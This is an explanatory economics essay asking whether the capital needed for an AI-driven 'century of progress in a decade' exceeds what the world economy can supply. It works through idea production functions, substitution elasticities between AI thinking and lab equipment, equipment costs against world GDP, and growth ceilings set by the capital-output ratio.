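# Whether the physical capital needed for a technology explosion is too large for the world economy

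## What is being asked, and the quantities needed to answer it

A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often picture the world making as much progress in ten years or less as it did in the last hundred, once AI systems do most of the research. One economic objection is that research and industry need laboratories, factories, power plants and machines, which cost money and take time to build, and the world economy may be too small to supply enough of them that quickly.

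Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, makes a detailed case for expecting a technology explosion. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than worldwide human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. They argue that once the AI total rivals the human one, the combined effort should rise steeply, and the pace of discovery should rise with it. To illustrate the speed, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925, the first moon landing takes place in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

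A technology explosion is easy to confuse with an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in the capability of AI itself. An intelligence explosion could happen if AI systems became good enough at AI research to design better successors, which then did the same. It needs chips and electricity, but much of it could take place in software, on existing computers.

An industrial explosion is rapid, sustained growth in physical production, driven by machines that build more machines. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note, Forethought expects this growth to start later than an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. Its reason is that a newly trained AI system can run as millions of copies at once, while building millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

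A technology explosion concerns what people and machines know how to make. It could follow from an intelligence explosion and lead to an industrial explosion, but neither step is guaranteed, and the capital objection applies differently to each.

### Two forms of the objection

The research form of the objection is that the equipment and experiments needed for discovery will run short. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise it against their own argument. In their basic model, research is pure thought, but they concede that actual research also involves physical tinkering, experiments that have to run one after another, lab equipment, and pilot plants (small factories that test a process before anyone builds the full-size version). Capital complements labour in research, so adding more AI thinking to a fixed stock of equipment produces smaller and smaller gains. Even with these limits, they judge a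 century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

Only part of that list is about capital. A large enough budget buys more equipment and pilot plants, but it can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow its patients for five years. That delay can't be estimated by comparing costs with world GDP.

According to the production form of the objection, discoveries change little until somebody builds the means to use them. For example, a better battery design doesn't help drivers until there is a factory to make the battery, materials to supply the factory, and a network of chargers. This form of the objection concerns most of the economy's physical capital.

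The world could meet the research requirement but not the production one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, for example, discovered nuclear fission in 1938 with apparatus that fit on a laboratory bench, but generating a useful share of any country's electricity from it took many large power stations and several decades. Ten years of very fast research might similarly produce many proven designs but few of the factories needed to build them. That would still be a technology explosion, and it would still matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would cause most of the problems that worry them, including new weapons, even without an industrial explosion.

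The separation is not complete. Forethought points out that some kinds of technology may not speed up until an industrial explosion is under way, because the experiments depend on physical infrastructure that does not yet exist. High-energy physics seems to be one example, since its experiments need very large machines. By contrast, the production form of the objection hardly applies to research in mathematics.

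### The accounting terms, with a small example

Both forms of the objection compare an amount of capital with the size of an economy. Physical capital means long-lasting goods that are made and then used in production, such as buildings, machines, power plants, laboratories and computers. It is a stock, which is measured at a point in time. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services an economy makes in a year, is a flow, which is measured over a period.

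The people of a hypothetical small island produce $100 of goods and services a year, using $350 of buildings and machines. They consume $75 of the output and invest $25 in new and replacement capital, so the investment share is 25%. The capital-output ratio is $350 divided by $100 a year, or 3.5 years, which means the island's capital is worth three and a half years of its output. People usually leave off the unit and write 3.5.

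If 4% of the capital wears out each year, the islanders lose $14 of buildings and machines annually, and $14 of their $25 goes to replacing them. The remaining $11 raises their capital to $361 next year, an increase of about 3%.

Now suppose that one year the same people, with the same $350 of capital, produce $101.25 of output. No input has grown, so the gain must come from better methods or better organisation. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Here it has risen by 1.25%. TFP is the usual measure of the level of technology, but it is measured indirectly. Statisticians estimate how much of the growth in output extra labour and capital can explain, and count the rest as growth in TFP.

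Capital-output ratios differ considerably between industries. According to Forethought, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", evidently by mistake), so its capital was worth roughly two years of output. Whole economies have higher ratios, partly because their capital includes houses, roads and other structures that last a long time and provide a modest service each year.

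### The size of the world economy

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes world GDP in two versions. Its April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others. The IMF's October forecast raised the market-rate figure to more than $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a data graphic. The arithmetic below uses the April figures because both come from the same forecast.

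The other quantities in the table are round working values that are accurate enough for this kind of calculation but do not come from an official release. The World Bank publishes yearly data on investment, and UNESCO and the OECD do the same for research and development (R&D).

| Quantity | Value | Kind | What it omits or blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP, market exchange rates, 2026 | $126.3 trillion (IMF, April projection) | Flow | Unpaid work; low local prices in poorer countries |
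| World GDP, PPP, 2026 | $222.8 trillion (IMF, April projection) | Flow | Unpaid work; the world price of traded machinery |
| Investment share of world GDP | About 25% (rounded), or $32 trillion a year | Flow | How much merely replaces worn-out capital |
| World stock of produced capital | About 3.5 years of GDP (rounded), or $440 trillion | Stock | Land, minerals and human skills; how much of the stock is housing |
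| R&D share of world GDP | About 2% (rounded), or $2.5 trillion a year | Flow | Informal tinkering; how much pays for equipment |

Which GDP figure to use depends on what the money is for. Market exchange rates suit goods that trade at a world price, such as chips, turbines or precision machine tools. PPP is a better measure of how much the world could build with local workers and materials, because a bricklayer in a poor country is paid far fewer dollars for the same work than one in a rich country. The PPP total is 76% larger than the market total, so someone can make the same capital requirement look much smaller or larger by choosing which total to divide by.

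World GDP is also not a budget that any one body controls. The United States and China together produce more than 42% of it, according to Voronoi, and the rest comes from many governments, firms and households with other plans for their income. Comparing a cost with world GDP shows whether it is physically conceivable, but is much weaker evidence of whether anyone would agree to pay it.

The capital stock is the least certain of the rounded values. Statisticians mostly estimate it by adding up past investment and subtracting assumed wear, so different assumptions give different totals. A ratio of capital to annual output of 3 would mean a stock of about $380 trillion, and a ratio of 4 about $505 trillion. One check is that the island above, which has the same proportions as the world in the table, has capital growth of about 3% a year, close to the actual growth of world output. The Korea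 Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the IMF's October figures as 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. The rounded values are therefore at least consistent with each other, if the 4% depreciation rate is right.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US National Science Foundation data in which labour makes up around 70% of R&D spending. If the American proportion held everywhere, some $750 billion a year would be left worldwide for equipment, buildings and materials. National accounts now treat R&D as a kind of investment, so adding the R&D share to the investment share would count R&D twice.

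### Dollars against dollars a year

Suppose a programme of automated factories needs $250 trillion of buildings and machines. That is a stock, whereas world GDP, about $126 trillion, is a yearly flow. Dividing the stock by the flow gives a length of time, about two years of world output. Whether the world can afford the programme depends on how many years are available to build it.

Completing the $250 trillion programme in two years would take nearly all of world output, leaving almost nothing for food or other consumption. Spread over ten years, it would cost $25 trillion a year, or about 20% of 2026 GDP, and over thirty years a little over $8 trillion a year, or less than 7%. These shares somewhat overstate the burden because the economy would grow in the meantime. At 3% annual growth, the world would produce about $1,450 trillion over ten years, and the programme would take 17% of that.

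Depreciation, however, adds to the burden. At 4% a year, the finished factories would lose $10 trillion of value annually, which would have to be replaced. A programme of $25 trillion a year would be smaller than the world's current total investment of $32 trillion, but nearly twice its net investment. If the world has the same proportions as the island, about $18 trillion of the total only replaces worn-out capital, leaving about $14 trillion of net investment.

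The world's existing capital stock is around three and a half times world GDP, so a requirement of "several times world GDP" is not unusual in itself. The difficulty is accumulating that much capital quickly, since the existing stock took many decades to build.

### Two meanings of "a century in a decade"

A technology explosion is usually measured against a century of progress, which can mean either technological progress or economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse use technological progress, and define the century as one in which the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, about the average since 1930, and TFP grows by a steady 1.25% a year. World output has grown faster than TFP, at around 3% a year, because the world has added workers and machines as well as ideas. Compounded over a century, this difference in rates makes a century of economic growth much larger than a century of technological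 progress.

| | A century of technology | A century of output |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | TFP | Real GDP |
| Usual growth per year | 1.25% | 3% |
| Increase over 100 years | About 3.5 times | About 19 times |
| Growth per year to do it in ten years | About 13% | About 34% |
| Doubling time at that pace | 5.6 years | 2.3 years |

The factor of 19 is sensitive to the growth rate. World growth averaged 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2017 when the IMF weights countries by PPP, and 2.4% when it weights them by market exchange rates. A hundred years at those rates would multiply output by about 26 and 11 respectively, both well above 3.5.

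The two meanings require very different amounts of capital. If the capital-output ratio stays at 3.5, a nineteenfold rise in output needs a nineteenfold rise in capital within ten years, from roughly $440 trillion to about $8,500 trillion at today's prices. A 3.5-fold rise in TFP needs no extra capital in theory, because by definition it means that the same workers with the same capital produce 3.5 times as much. The world may well be unable to build nineteen times its present capital in a decade, but that would not refute the claim that MacAskill and Moorhouse actually define. Their examples do make the two meanings easy to confuse, because their list of the past century's achievements puts quantum theory and the structure of DNA next to national electricity grids, and a grid is as much an achievement of construction as of knowledge.

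New technology mostly arrives inside new equipment, so the quantity of capital might stay level while much of it had to be replaced, which also costs money. And since statisticians calculate TFP as a residual from output, a discovery that nobody has put to use adds nothing to it. The 1.25% comes from a century in which firms built the plants that their discoveries called for, at the ordinary pace. If research ran ten times faster and construction did not, measured TFP could rise rather little even as knowledge advanced far ahead of it. The sensible target for the research form of the objection is therefore a body of working designs and methods that would raise TFP about 3.5-fold once the usual investment had followed. The production form has to include that investment in its target.

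The decade MacAskill and Moorhouse mean starts soon after AI systems match the combined research effort of humans, not in 2025. They allow that a fixed lag of a few years could come before the extra research shows up as progress. The world will have more capital by the time the decade starts than it has in 2026, and the later the start, the more there will be to invest. An economy that grows by 3% a year is a third larger after ten years.

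## How much equipment and experiment a century of research would need

To meet the research form of the objection, ten years of research would have to produce the designs and methods that could eventually raise TFP about 3.5-fold. How much equipment this would take depends on how much research effort a faster pace requires and how well AI thinking can make up for missing equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers both in a small model, mostly in its footnotes.

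### Why research effort has to rise 600-fold or more

Economists use an idea production function to describe how research effort turns into new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

Growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time raises the pace of progress about 1.7-fold. The exponent β accounts for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth from a given research effort to about a fifth.

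The values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which found research effort rising across many industries while results per researcher fell. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, the paper estimates β at 3.1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The 0.75 is an assumption, because historical data can't easily separate duplication from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

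In this model, steady progress needs steadily growing effort. If S grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or the ordinary 1.25% a year. For progress to be ten times as fast, S must first increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because duplication wastes more than half of the extra effort. Discoveries then get harder ten times as fast, so S must keep growing by 40% a year. Over ten years, that growth multiplies S by another 29, bringing it to about 21.5 × 29, or 620, times its starting level.

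The 29 is a little low because it compounds growth only once a year. Over an ordinary century, 4% annual growth multiplies research effort by about 50. A compressed century faces the same increase in difficulty, so it needs the same factor of 50, which brings the total to about 1,100. The paper's main text rounds to 1,000, so the difference barely affects the argument there, but it nearly doubles the cost of equipment at the end of the decade.

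The total also depends on λ. If AI researchers never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1), the initial jump would be tenfold and the total about 500. With λ at 0.5, the jump would be a hundredfold and the total about 5,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that λ is above 0.5, and that it may be closer to 1 for AI. Part of the apparent duplication among humans arises because the most able people go into research first, so later recruits are less productive on average. This doesn't apply to AI, because extra copies of a system are as able as the first.

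In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for the ten years after it matches total human research effort. That multiplies it by about ten million, compared with the required 600 to 1,100. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of ordinary progress in the decade if research required only thinking.

### Adding equipment to the model

To allow for equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical inputs, P, which include manual work as well as capital:

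S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The exponents come from labour's 70% share of American R&D spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review of models in which AI speeds up AI research, explains why spending data can be used this way. An organisation that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how much 1% more of it would add to output. If 70% of the money goes on labour, then 1% more labour should add about 0.7% to research effort.

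The split probably overstates thinking's share, because the 70% includes the pay of technicians who prepare samples and run machines. Their manual work belongs in P by the paper's own definition. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also take over some of what laboratories now buy from outside, so they see no clear reason to lower the figure.

If P doesn't grow at all, a tenfold pace needs an initial jump in C of about 80-fold, 3.7 times the 21.5-fold jump in the version without equipment. After that, C has to grow by about 57% a year instead of 40%. By the end of the decade, C must have risen about 10,000-fold if S needs to rise 620-fold, or about 22,000-fold if S needs to rise 1,100-fold.

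The main text allows for a 10,000-fold increase and compares it with a projected rise in AI research effort of at least ten billion-fold. This conflicts with the paper's table, where the conservative figure is ten million-fold. Even that is several hundred times the larger requirement, so on these assumptions a shortage of equipment hardly matters.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give three reasons, which don't rely on the formula, for judging the century more likely than not despite the physical limits:

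- **Progress is an average across fields.** Medicine and high-energy physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology raced ahead. Fields that depend on experiments could still advance through theory, old data and simulation.
- **Abundant thinking would make each experiment count for more.** It would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing experiments and analysing the results. The high value of experiments would also draw in money, people and eventually robots to run more of them.
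- **AI researchers would have advantages that humans lack.** Developers could optimise them for research, and they could master many fields at once or spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on a single problem. The authors point out that Einstein did not arrive at general relativity just by piling up data.

The third reason is about the supply of thinking, which is not the scarce input here, so it helps only to the extent that better thinking can replace experiments. The second reason is partly a claim that it can, and partly a prediction that P will grow. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on how well thinking can substitute for experiments, and using the Cobb-Douglas form means assuming an answer to that question.

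### When thinking can't replace equipment

In the Cobb-Douglas version, thinking can replace equipment without limit. It implies that if the world lost 99.9% of its laboratories and instruments, researchers could keep up today's pace of discovery with about 19 times as much thinking. Few experimental scientists would believe that. The formula may still be a good approximation for small changes in the mix of inputs, where economists normally use it, but an AI-driven technology explosion would change the mix by a factor of thousands.

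The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Cobb-Douglas fixes it at exactly 1. Below 1, the scarcer input ends up limiting output, however much there is of the other. At an elasticity of 0.5 and with the same 70:30 split, the formula for research effort becomes:

1/S = 0.7/C + 0.3/P

All three quantities equal 1 today. As C grows, 0.7/C shrinks towards zero, so if P stays at 1, S can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The pace of progress is S raised to the power of 0.75, so it can't exceed about 2.5 times the ordinary pace, however much AI is added.

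Even that pace doesn't last, because discoveries keep getting harder while research effort stays at its limit. Running the idea production function forward for ten years with S at 3.3 gives about 18 years of ordinary progress. If equipment grew by its usual 4% a year during the decade, it would give about 21 years.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, holding P fixed and assuming unlimited AI from the first day. These results come from extending MacAskill and Moorhouse's model and are not figures they report.

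| Elasticity between C and P | Most that S can rise | Pace of progress at the start | Ordinary years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 2.5 times | 18 |
| 0.7 | 17-fold | 8 times | 41 |
| 0.76 | 45-fold | 17 times | 61 |
| 0.8 | 123-fold | 37 times | 83 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The outcome is very sensitive to the elasticity. With no new equipment, unlimited thinking could produce the full century of research at an elasticity of about 0.82, but less than a fifth of it at 0.5. Real AI would fall short of these limits, especially at higher elasticities, where research effort approaches its limit slowly. At 0.8, for example, a 10,000-fold increase in thinking raises research effort 53-fold, while the limit is 123-fold.

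### What the elasticity seems to be

An elasticity of 0.5 is low but not unreasonable. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on labour markets in developing countries, cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States is 0.5 to 0.7. That estimate is for production in general, though, and research could be different.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated the elasticity for research itself, using US data from 1968 to 2019. They measured new ideas by patent applications, research labour by hours worked in scientific, engineering and similar occupations, and R&D capital by adding up past investment, less 15% depreciation a year. They looked for the elasticity that best explained both the flow of patents and how spending divided between labour and capital as their prices changed.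 The two versions that fitted the data best gave 0.79 and 0.76, both clearly below 1. Other versions, which fitted worse, gave anything from 0.74 to 2.5.

In the table, values of 0.76 to 0.79 correspond to roughly 60 to 80 years of progress in a decade with no new equipment. But in the version that gave 0.76, Growiec and colleagues also estimated capital's share of research at 42% instead of 30%. With that share, research effort can rise only 16-fold, and the decade produces about 41 years of progress.

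These numbers have two limitations. The investment series behind the capital stock estimates covers all R&D spending, including researchers' pay, so it measures equipment only loosely. The data also cover a narrow range. R&D capital per worker roughly doubled over the whole period, whereas an AI explosion would reduce capital relative to thinking by a factor of thousands. An elasticity that fits the historical data may not hold for such a large change in the opposite direction.

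Growiec and colleagues also argue that ideas may not be getting harder to find, and that researchers have instead lacked the increasingly sophisticated equipment needed to find them. If so, the β of 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues partly measures a shortage of capital. The table combines that value with a low elasticity, so it may count the shortage twice and make the outlook too pessimistic.

AI research offers another test, because its main physical input, computing power, is relatively easy to measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It examines how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If companies shift heavily towards the cheaper input, computing power and labour are good substitutes.

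When they measured computing power directly, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing power. They then measured it by the number of experiments a company can afford at the scale of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become much cheaper. On this measure the estimate was −0.10, which isn't statistically different from zero. A true value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

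When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, their higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although they describe the split between their two results as holding up in all their checks. The lower estimate has a more basic problem. They had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company can run constant, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

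Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote that later review, which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so it also suggests asking research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Other modellers have mostly gone ahead without conclusive evidence. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 between computing power and scientists in its main model, though it tests the assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing power for experiments could hold back progress but leaves it out of the model.

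The best available estimate for research as a whole is therefore a little under 0.8, but it comes from conditions that barely resemble the ones in question. The evidence for AI research is compatible with almost any value.

### The bill against world GDP

If thinking can't fully replace equipment, the world can still buy more equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate the cost, so the calculation below is not theirs. It starts from a rough figure of $750 billion a year for non-labour research spending, or about 0.6% of world GDP.

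If AI is unlimited and the elasticity is 0.5, research effort (S) is always 3.3 times the input of equipment and experiments (P). The initial 21.5-fold jump in research effort would therefore need 6.5 times as much P. That would cost about $4.9 trillion a year, or 4% of world GDP, which is less than a sixth of what the world already invests.

The later years are much harder, because P has to grow by 40% or more every year to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. If S rises 620-fold, P must reach 186 times its present level by year ten, which would cost about 110% of today's GDP. With the more exact figure of 1,100 for S, P must rise about 330-fold, at a cost of nearly 200% of today's GDP.

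| Elasticity between C and P | P at the start | Cost, share of 2026 GDP | P in year ten | Cost, share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 21.5-fold | 13% | 620- to 1,100-fold | 370–650% |
| 0.5 | 6.5-fold | 4% | 186- to 330-fold | 110–200% |
| 0.7 | 1.3-fold | 0.8% | 37- to 66-fold | 22–39% |
| 0.76 | No increase | 0.6% | 14- to 24-fold | 8–14% |
| 0.8 | No increase | 0.6% | 5- to 9-fold | 3–5% |

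The top row can be checked another way. If research uses its inputs in fixed proportions, AI saves no equipment, and a century of research needs the same physical inputs however quickly it happens. If those inputs would ordinarily have grown by 4% a year, they add up to about 1,240 times this year's spending on them, or a little over 7 times one year's world GDP. Working ten times as fast also duplicates some work, which raises the total to about 16 times world GDP. At 3.4% annual growth, the rate Growiec and colleagues found for US R&D capital, the two totals would be about 5 and 10 times world GDP.

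Physical inputs worth seven years of present GDP would be a small burden over an ordinary century. If the world economy grew by 3% a year, it would produce about 600 times its present annual output in that time, and the inputs would take a little over 1% of the total. Supplying the same inputs in ten years would take more than half of world output over that decade.

If world GDP grows at an ordinary 3% a year, the 110–200% of today's GDP required at an elasticity of 0.5 would be roughly 80–150% of GDP in year ten, which is still impossible. If the new technology had already raised output 3.5-fold by then, the share would be more like 30–60%, but that assumes the economy adopts discoveries as fast as researchers make them. Better technology should also make research equipment cheaper, although this partly overlaps with the gain in output.

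If the elasticity is as low as 0.5, the equipment needed for a century of research in a decade is too much for the world economy, unless industry itself is growing fast enough to supply it. The equipment would have to increase by 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years, and no large industrial sector could keep that up for long in an economy growing at 3%. With elasticities near the 0.76 and 0.79 that Growiec and colleagues prefer, a century of research in a decade looks affordable. The final year would cost roughly 3% to 14% of today's GDP, and the higher figure is about half of what the world now invests.

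These figures all measure spending, which is only a proxy for capital. Some of the $750 billion pays for materials and electricity that laboratories use up within the year. The rest pays for equipment, which has to be built before it can be used. Suppose the whole sum were the annual cost of using equipment that loses 15% of its value a year, the rate Growiec and colleagues assume, and has to earn its owners a 5% annual return. The equipment would then be worth about $3.8 trillion. Having 6.5 times as much at the start of the decade would mean building another $21 trillion of it beforehand, about a sixth of a year's world output.

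Fast growth then keeps the cost high, because a stock of equipment that expands by 40% a year and loses 15% to wear needs annual investment equal to 55% of its value. That is nearly three times the 20% it would cost just to use the equipment, so the figures in the table are too low to the extent that P consists of capital. They also leave out the chips and power stations that run the AI, which would be a considerable expense.

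### Experiments that have to wait for each other

If researchers need the results of one five-year drug trial before they can design the next, they can run twenty rounds in a century and two in a decade, however large the budget.

Spending more money can shorten the sequence to some extent, because researchers can test later variations before they know which earlier ones work. Suppose each round of trials compares three versions of a treatment, and the next round tests three variations of the winner. Four rounds take twenty years and involve 12 versions. Testing every possible combination at once would take five years but involve 81 versions. Each further round included in the single test saves another five years but triples the number of versions to pay for, so eight rounds would require 6,561 versions instead of 24, and twenty rounds would require about 3.5 billion.

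MacAskill and Moorhouse include a variant of their model that behaves in a similar way, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Researchers do the work that they can do in parallel first, until almost nothing useful is left except waiting for experiments. The pace of progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort:

Growth rate of A = θ × ln S

Here θ is a constant, and the authors choose the units of S so that 1% more effort raises the pace by 0.75% today, as in the main model. They also leave out the growing difficulty of research, an omission that favours their case. A ten-million-fold increase in S then raises the growth of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast. They concede that this is close enough to the tenfold target that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once they include that difficulty.

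The variant weakens the paper's main argument more than that remark suggests. Reaching the tenfold pace requires a 160,000-fold increase in research effort, so the 10,000-fold increase that the main text allows for would give a pace of only about 8 times normal. If equipment is also fixed, even with the generous Cobb-Douglas split, a ten million-fold increase in thinking raises S about 80,000-fold, which gives a pace of about 9.5 times normal. Progress at 8 or 9 times the normal pace would still count as a technology explosion, but the variant leaves out growing difficulty, which would slow it further.

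It is hard to say how much research is like a drug trial. A test of a new alloy or circuit may take hours or weeks, and many software experiments finish in minutes. Some delays in medicine are also administrative, and governments could remove them without any new science. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because of a rule requiring 15 days' public notice.

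Simulation could replace some of the slow steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which by one estimate would have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment. Simulation seems likely to help less in areas where nobody has collected the data yet, such as the effects of a new kind of drug over many years.

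Better-chosen experiments should also help. Researchers could take far more measurements from each patient, or they could find an early sign in the blood that predicts the patient's condition in five years, which would let later trials take months. They would first have to show that the sign predicts the outcome, which takes at least one full-length trial, so the saving would arrive well into the decade. Whitfill and Wu describe an equivalent in AI research, where a lab that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. In their model this doesn't remove the limit, because they treat the saving as a fixed number. If smarter AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the limit would keep rising.

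The remaining reply is that fields needing little equipment could make up for the others. This works for the sum of human knowledge, since mathematics could advance by a thousand years while medicine advances by ten, but it works less well for TFP. Suppose these fields account for a fifth of ordinary technological progress and the rest continue at their usual pace. To raise the average to ten times normal, these fields would have to advance 46 times as fast as usual. If the other fields advanced at 2.5 times their usual pace, the most that an elasticity of 0.5 allows with fixed equipment, these fields would still have to advance 40 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that averaging across fields is too simple for TFP, because an industry that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, and further advances in it then add less to the total.

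## The growth ceiling set by the ratio of capital to output

The production form of the objection depends on how fast an economy can add to its capital. The investment share, the capital-output ratio and the depreciation rate together determine a limit on growth. The disagreements are about what values to use for these three quantities.

### One year of accounts

An economy that produces $100 of output a year with $300 of capital has a capital-output ratio, v, of 3. If it invests 26% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, it gains $26 of capital and loses $15. Its capital grows by $11, or a little under 4%, and if the ratio stays at 3, output grows by the same percentage.

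More generally, an economy with output Y and capital K adds sY of capital in a year and loses δK, where s is the investment share and δ is the depreciation rate. Dividing the difference by K, which equals vY, gives the growth rate:

g = s/v − δ

The investment share can't exceed 100%. At that limit the economy would build $100 of capital, lose $15 to depreciation and grow by about 28% a year, doubling in just under three years. This is only an upper limit, because people would have nothing to live on. The table shows less extreme cases, with v still at 3 and δ at 5%.

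| Investment share | Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Time to a 19-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3.7% | 19 years | 1.4 times | 82 years |
| 50% | 12% | 6.3 years | 3 times | 27 years |
| 75% | 20% | 3.8 years | 6 times | 16 years |
| 100% | 28% | 2.8 years | 12 times | 12 years |

Depreciation affects the ceiling much less than the capital-output ratio does. Eliminating depreciation would raise the ceiling only to 33%, whereas halving the ratio would raise it to 62%.

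### A century of output and a century of technology

With a capital-to-output ratio of 3, the world economy couldn't grow by the 34% a year needed to raise output 19-fold in ten years, even if everybody stopped consuming.

The margin is fairly small, though, and it depends on the growth rate assumed for an ordinary century. At the IMF's lower figure of 2.4% a year, output grows about 11-fold in a century. Fitting that into a decade takes growth of 27% a year, just below the ceiling.

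The larger problem is that people have to consume part of output. If the world invested half its output, about twice the present share, output would only triple in ten years. To grow by 34% a year while investing 26% of output, the world would need a capital-output ratio of about 0.66, less than a quarter of the assumed value.

A 3.5-fold rise in TFP by definition needs no extra capital, so the formula doesn't limit it. Better technology raises the growth ceiling by lowering v, the ratio of capital to output. If the same $300 of capital produced $350 of output a year, v would fall to about 0.86, and investing 26% of output would expand the capital stock by 25% a year. How long this growth could last depends on whether the economy still needs human workers.

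### Why extra machines add less and less

The formula treats v as constant, but in today's economy a large increase in investment would push it up. The economist Robert Solow explained why in a 1956 growth model. Machines need people to work with them, and investment can't produce more people. As each worker's stock of equipment grows, each additional machine adds less to output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually there is nobody left to use another.

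A common approximation is that output rises with the cube root of capital when the workforce and technology stay the same. Doubling capital then raises output by only 26%. If the economy in the example invested everything it made for ten years, its capital would grow about fourfold but its output by only 61%, compared with the twelvefold rise in the table. The capital-output ratio would climb from 3 to nearly 8. Growth would stop once capital reached 17 times its original level and output 2.6 times, because replacing worn-out machines would then use up everything the economy produced.

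Diminishing returns would also end the boom that follows a 3.5-fold rise in TFP. Capital would grow quickly at first, but over several decades the ratio of capital to output would drift back towards 3. Output would end up about 6.5 times as high as without the rise in TFP, but most of the gain from extra capital would come after the decade in question.

### What changes when machines can do every task

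Under full automation, machines can do every task that production needs. A firm that builds a second factory can then build the workers for it too, so doubling the capital stock doubles output. Economists call this the AK model, after its formula:

Y = A × K

Here A is a constant equal to 1/v. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret A as the number of machines one machine can build in a year. When the ratio v is 3, a machine builds a third of another machine each year. The growth formula is the same as before, but v no longer rises as capital accumulates, so the formula now shows the actual effect of higher investment.

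Growth then accelerates if technology improves. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second, because each generation is better at building the next. If TFP rose 3.5-fold, the capital-output ratio v would fall from 3 to 0.86 and stay there. An economy that invested 26% of its output would then grow by 25% a year for as long as it could find the energy, land and materials.

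In many models the condition is weaker than full automation. Davidson notes that it's often enough for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to rise above 1, so that enough machines can make up for any missing worker. Trammell and Korinek put the current elasticity at no more than 1. Some tasks might still stay with people, which could hold back growth even if machines did nearly everything else.

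### What growth of 30% a year would take

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. With a capital-output ratio (v) of 3 and depreciation (δ) of 5%, that would require investing 105% of output. Explosive growth would therefore require the capital-output ratio to fall, to about 0.74 at an investment share of 26%.

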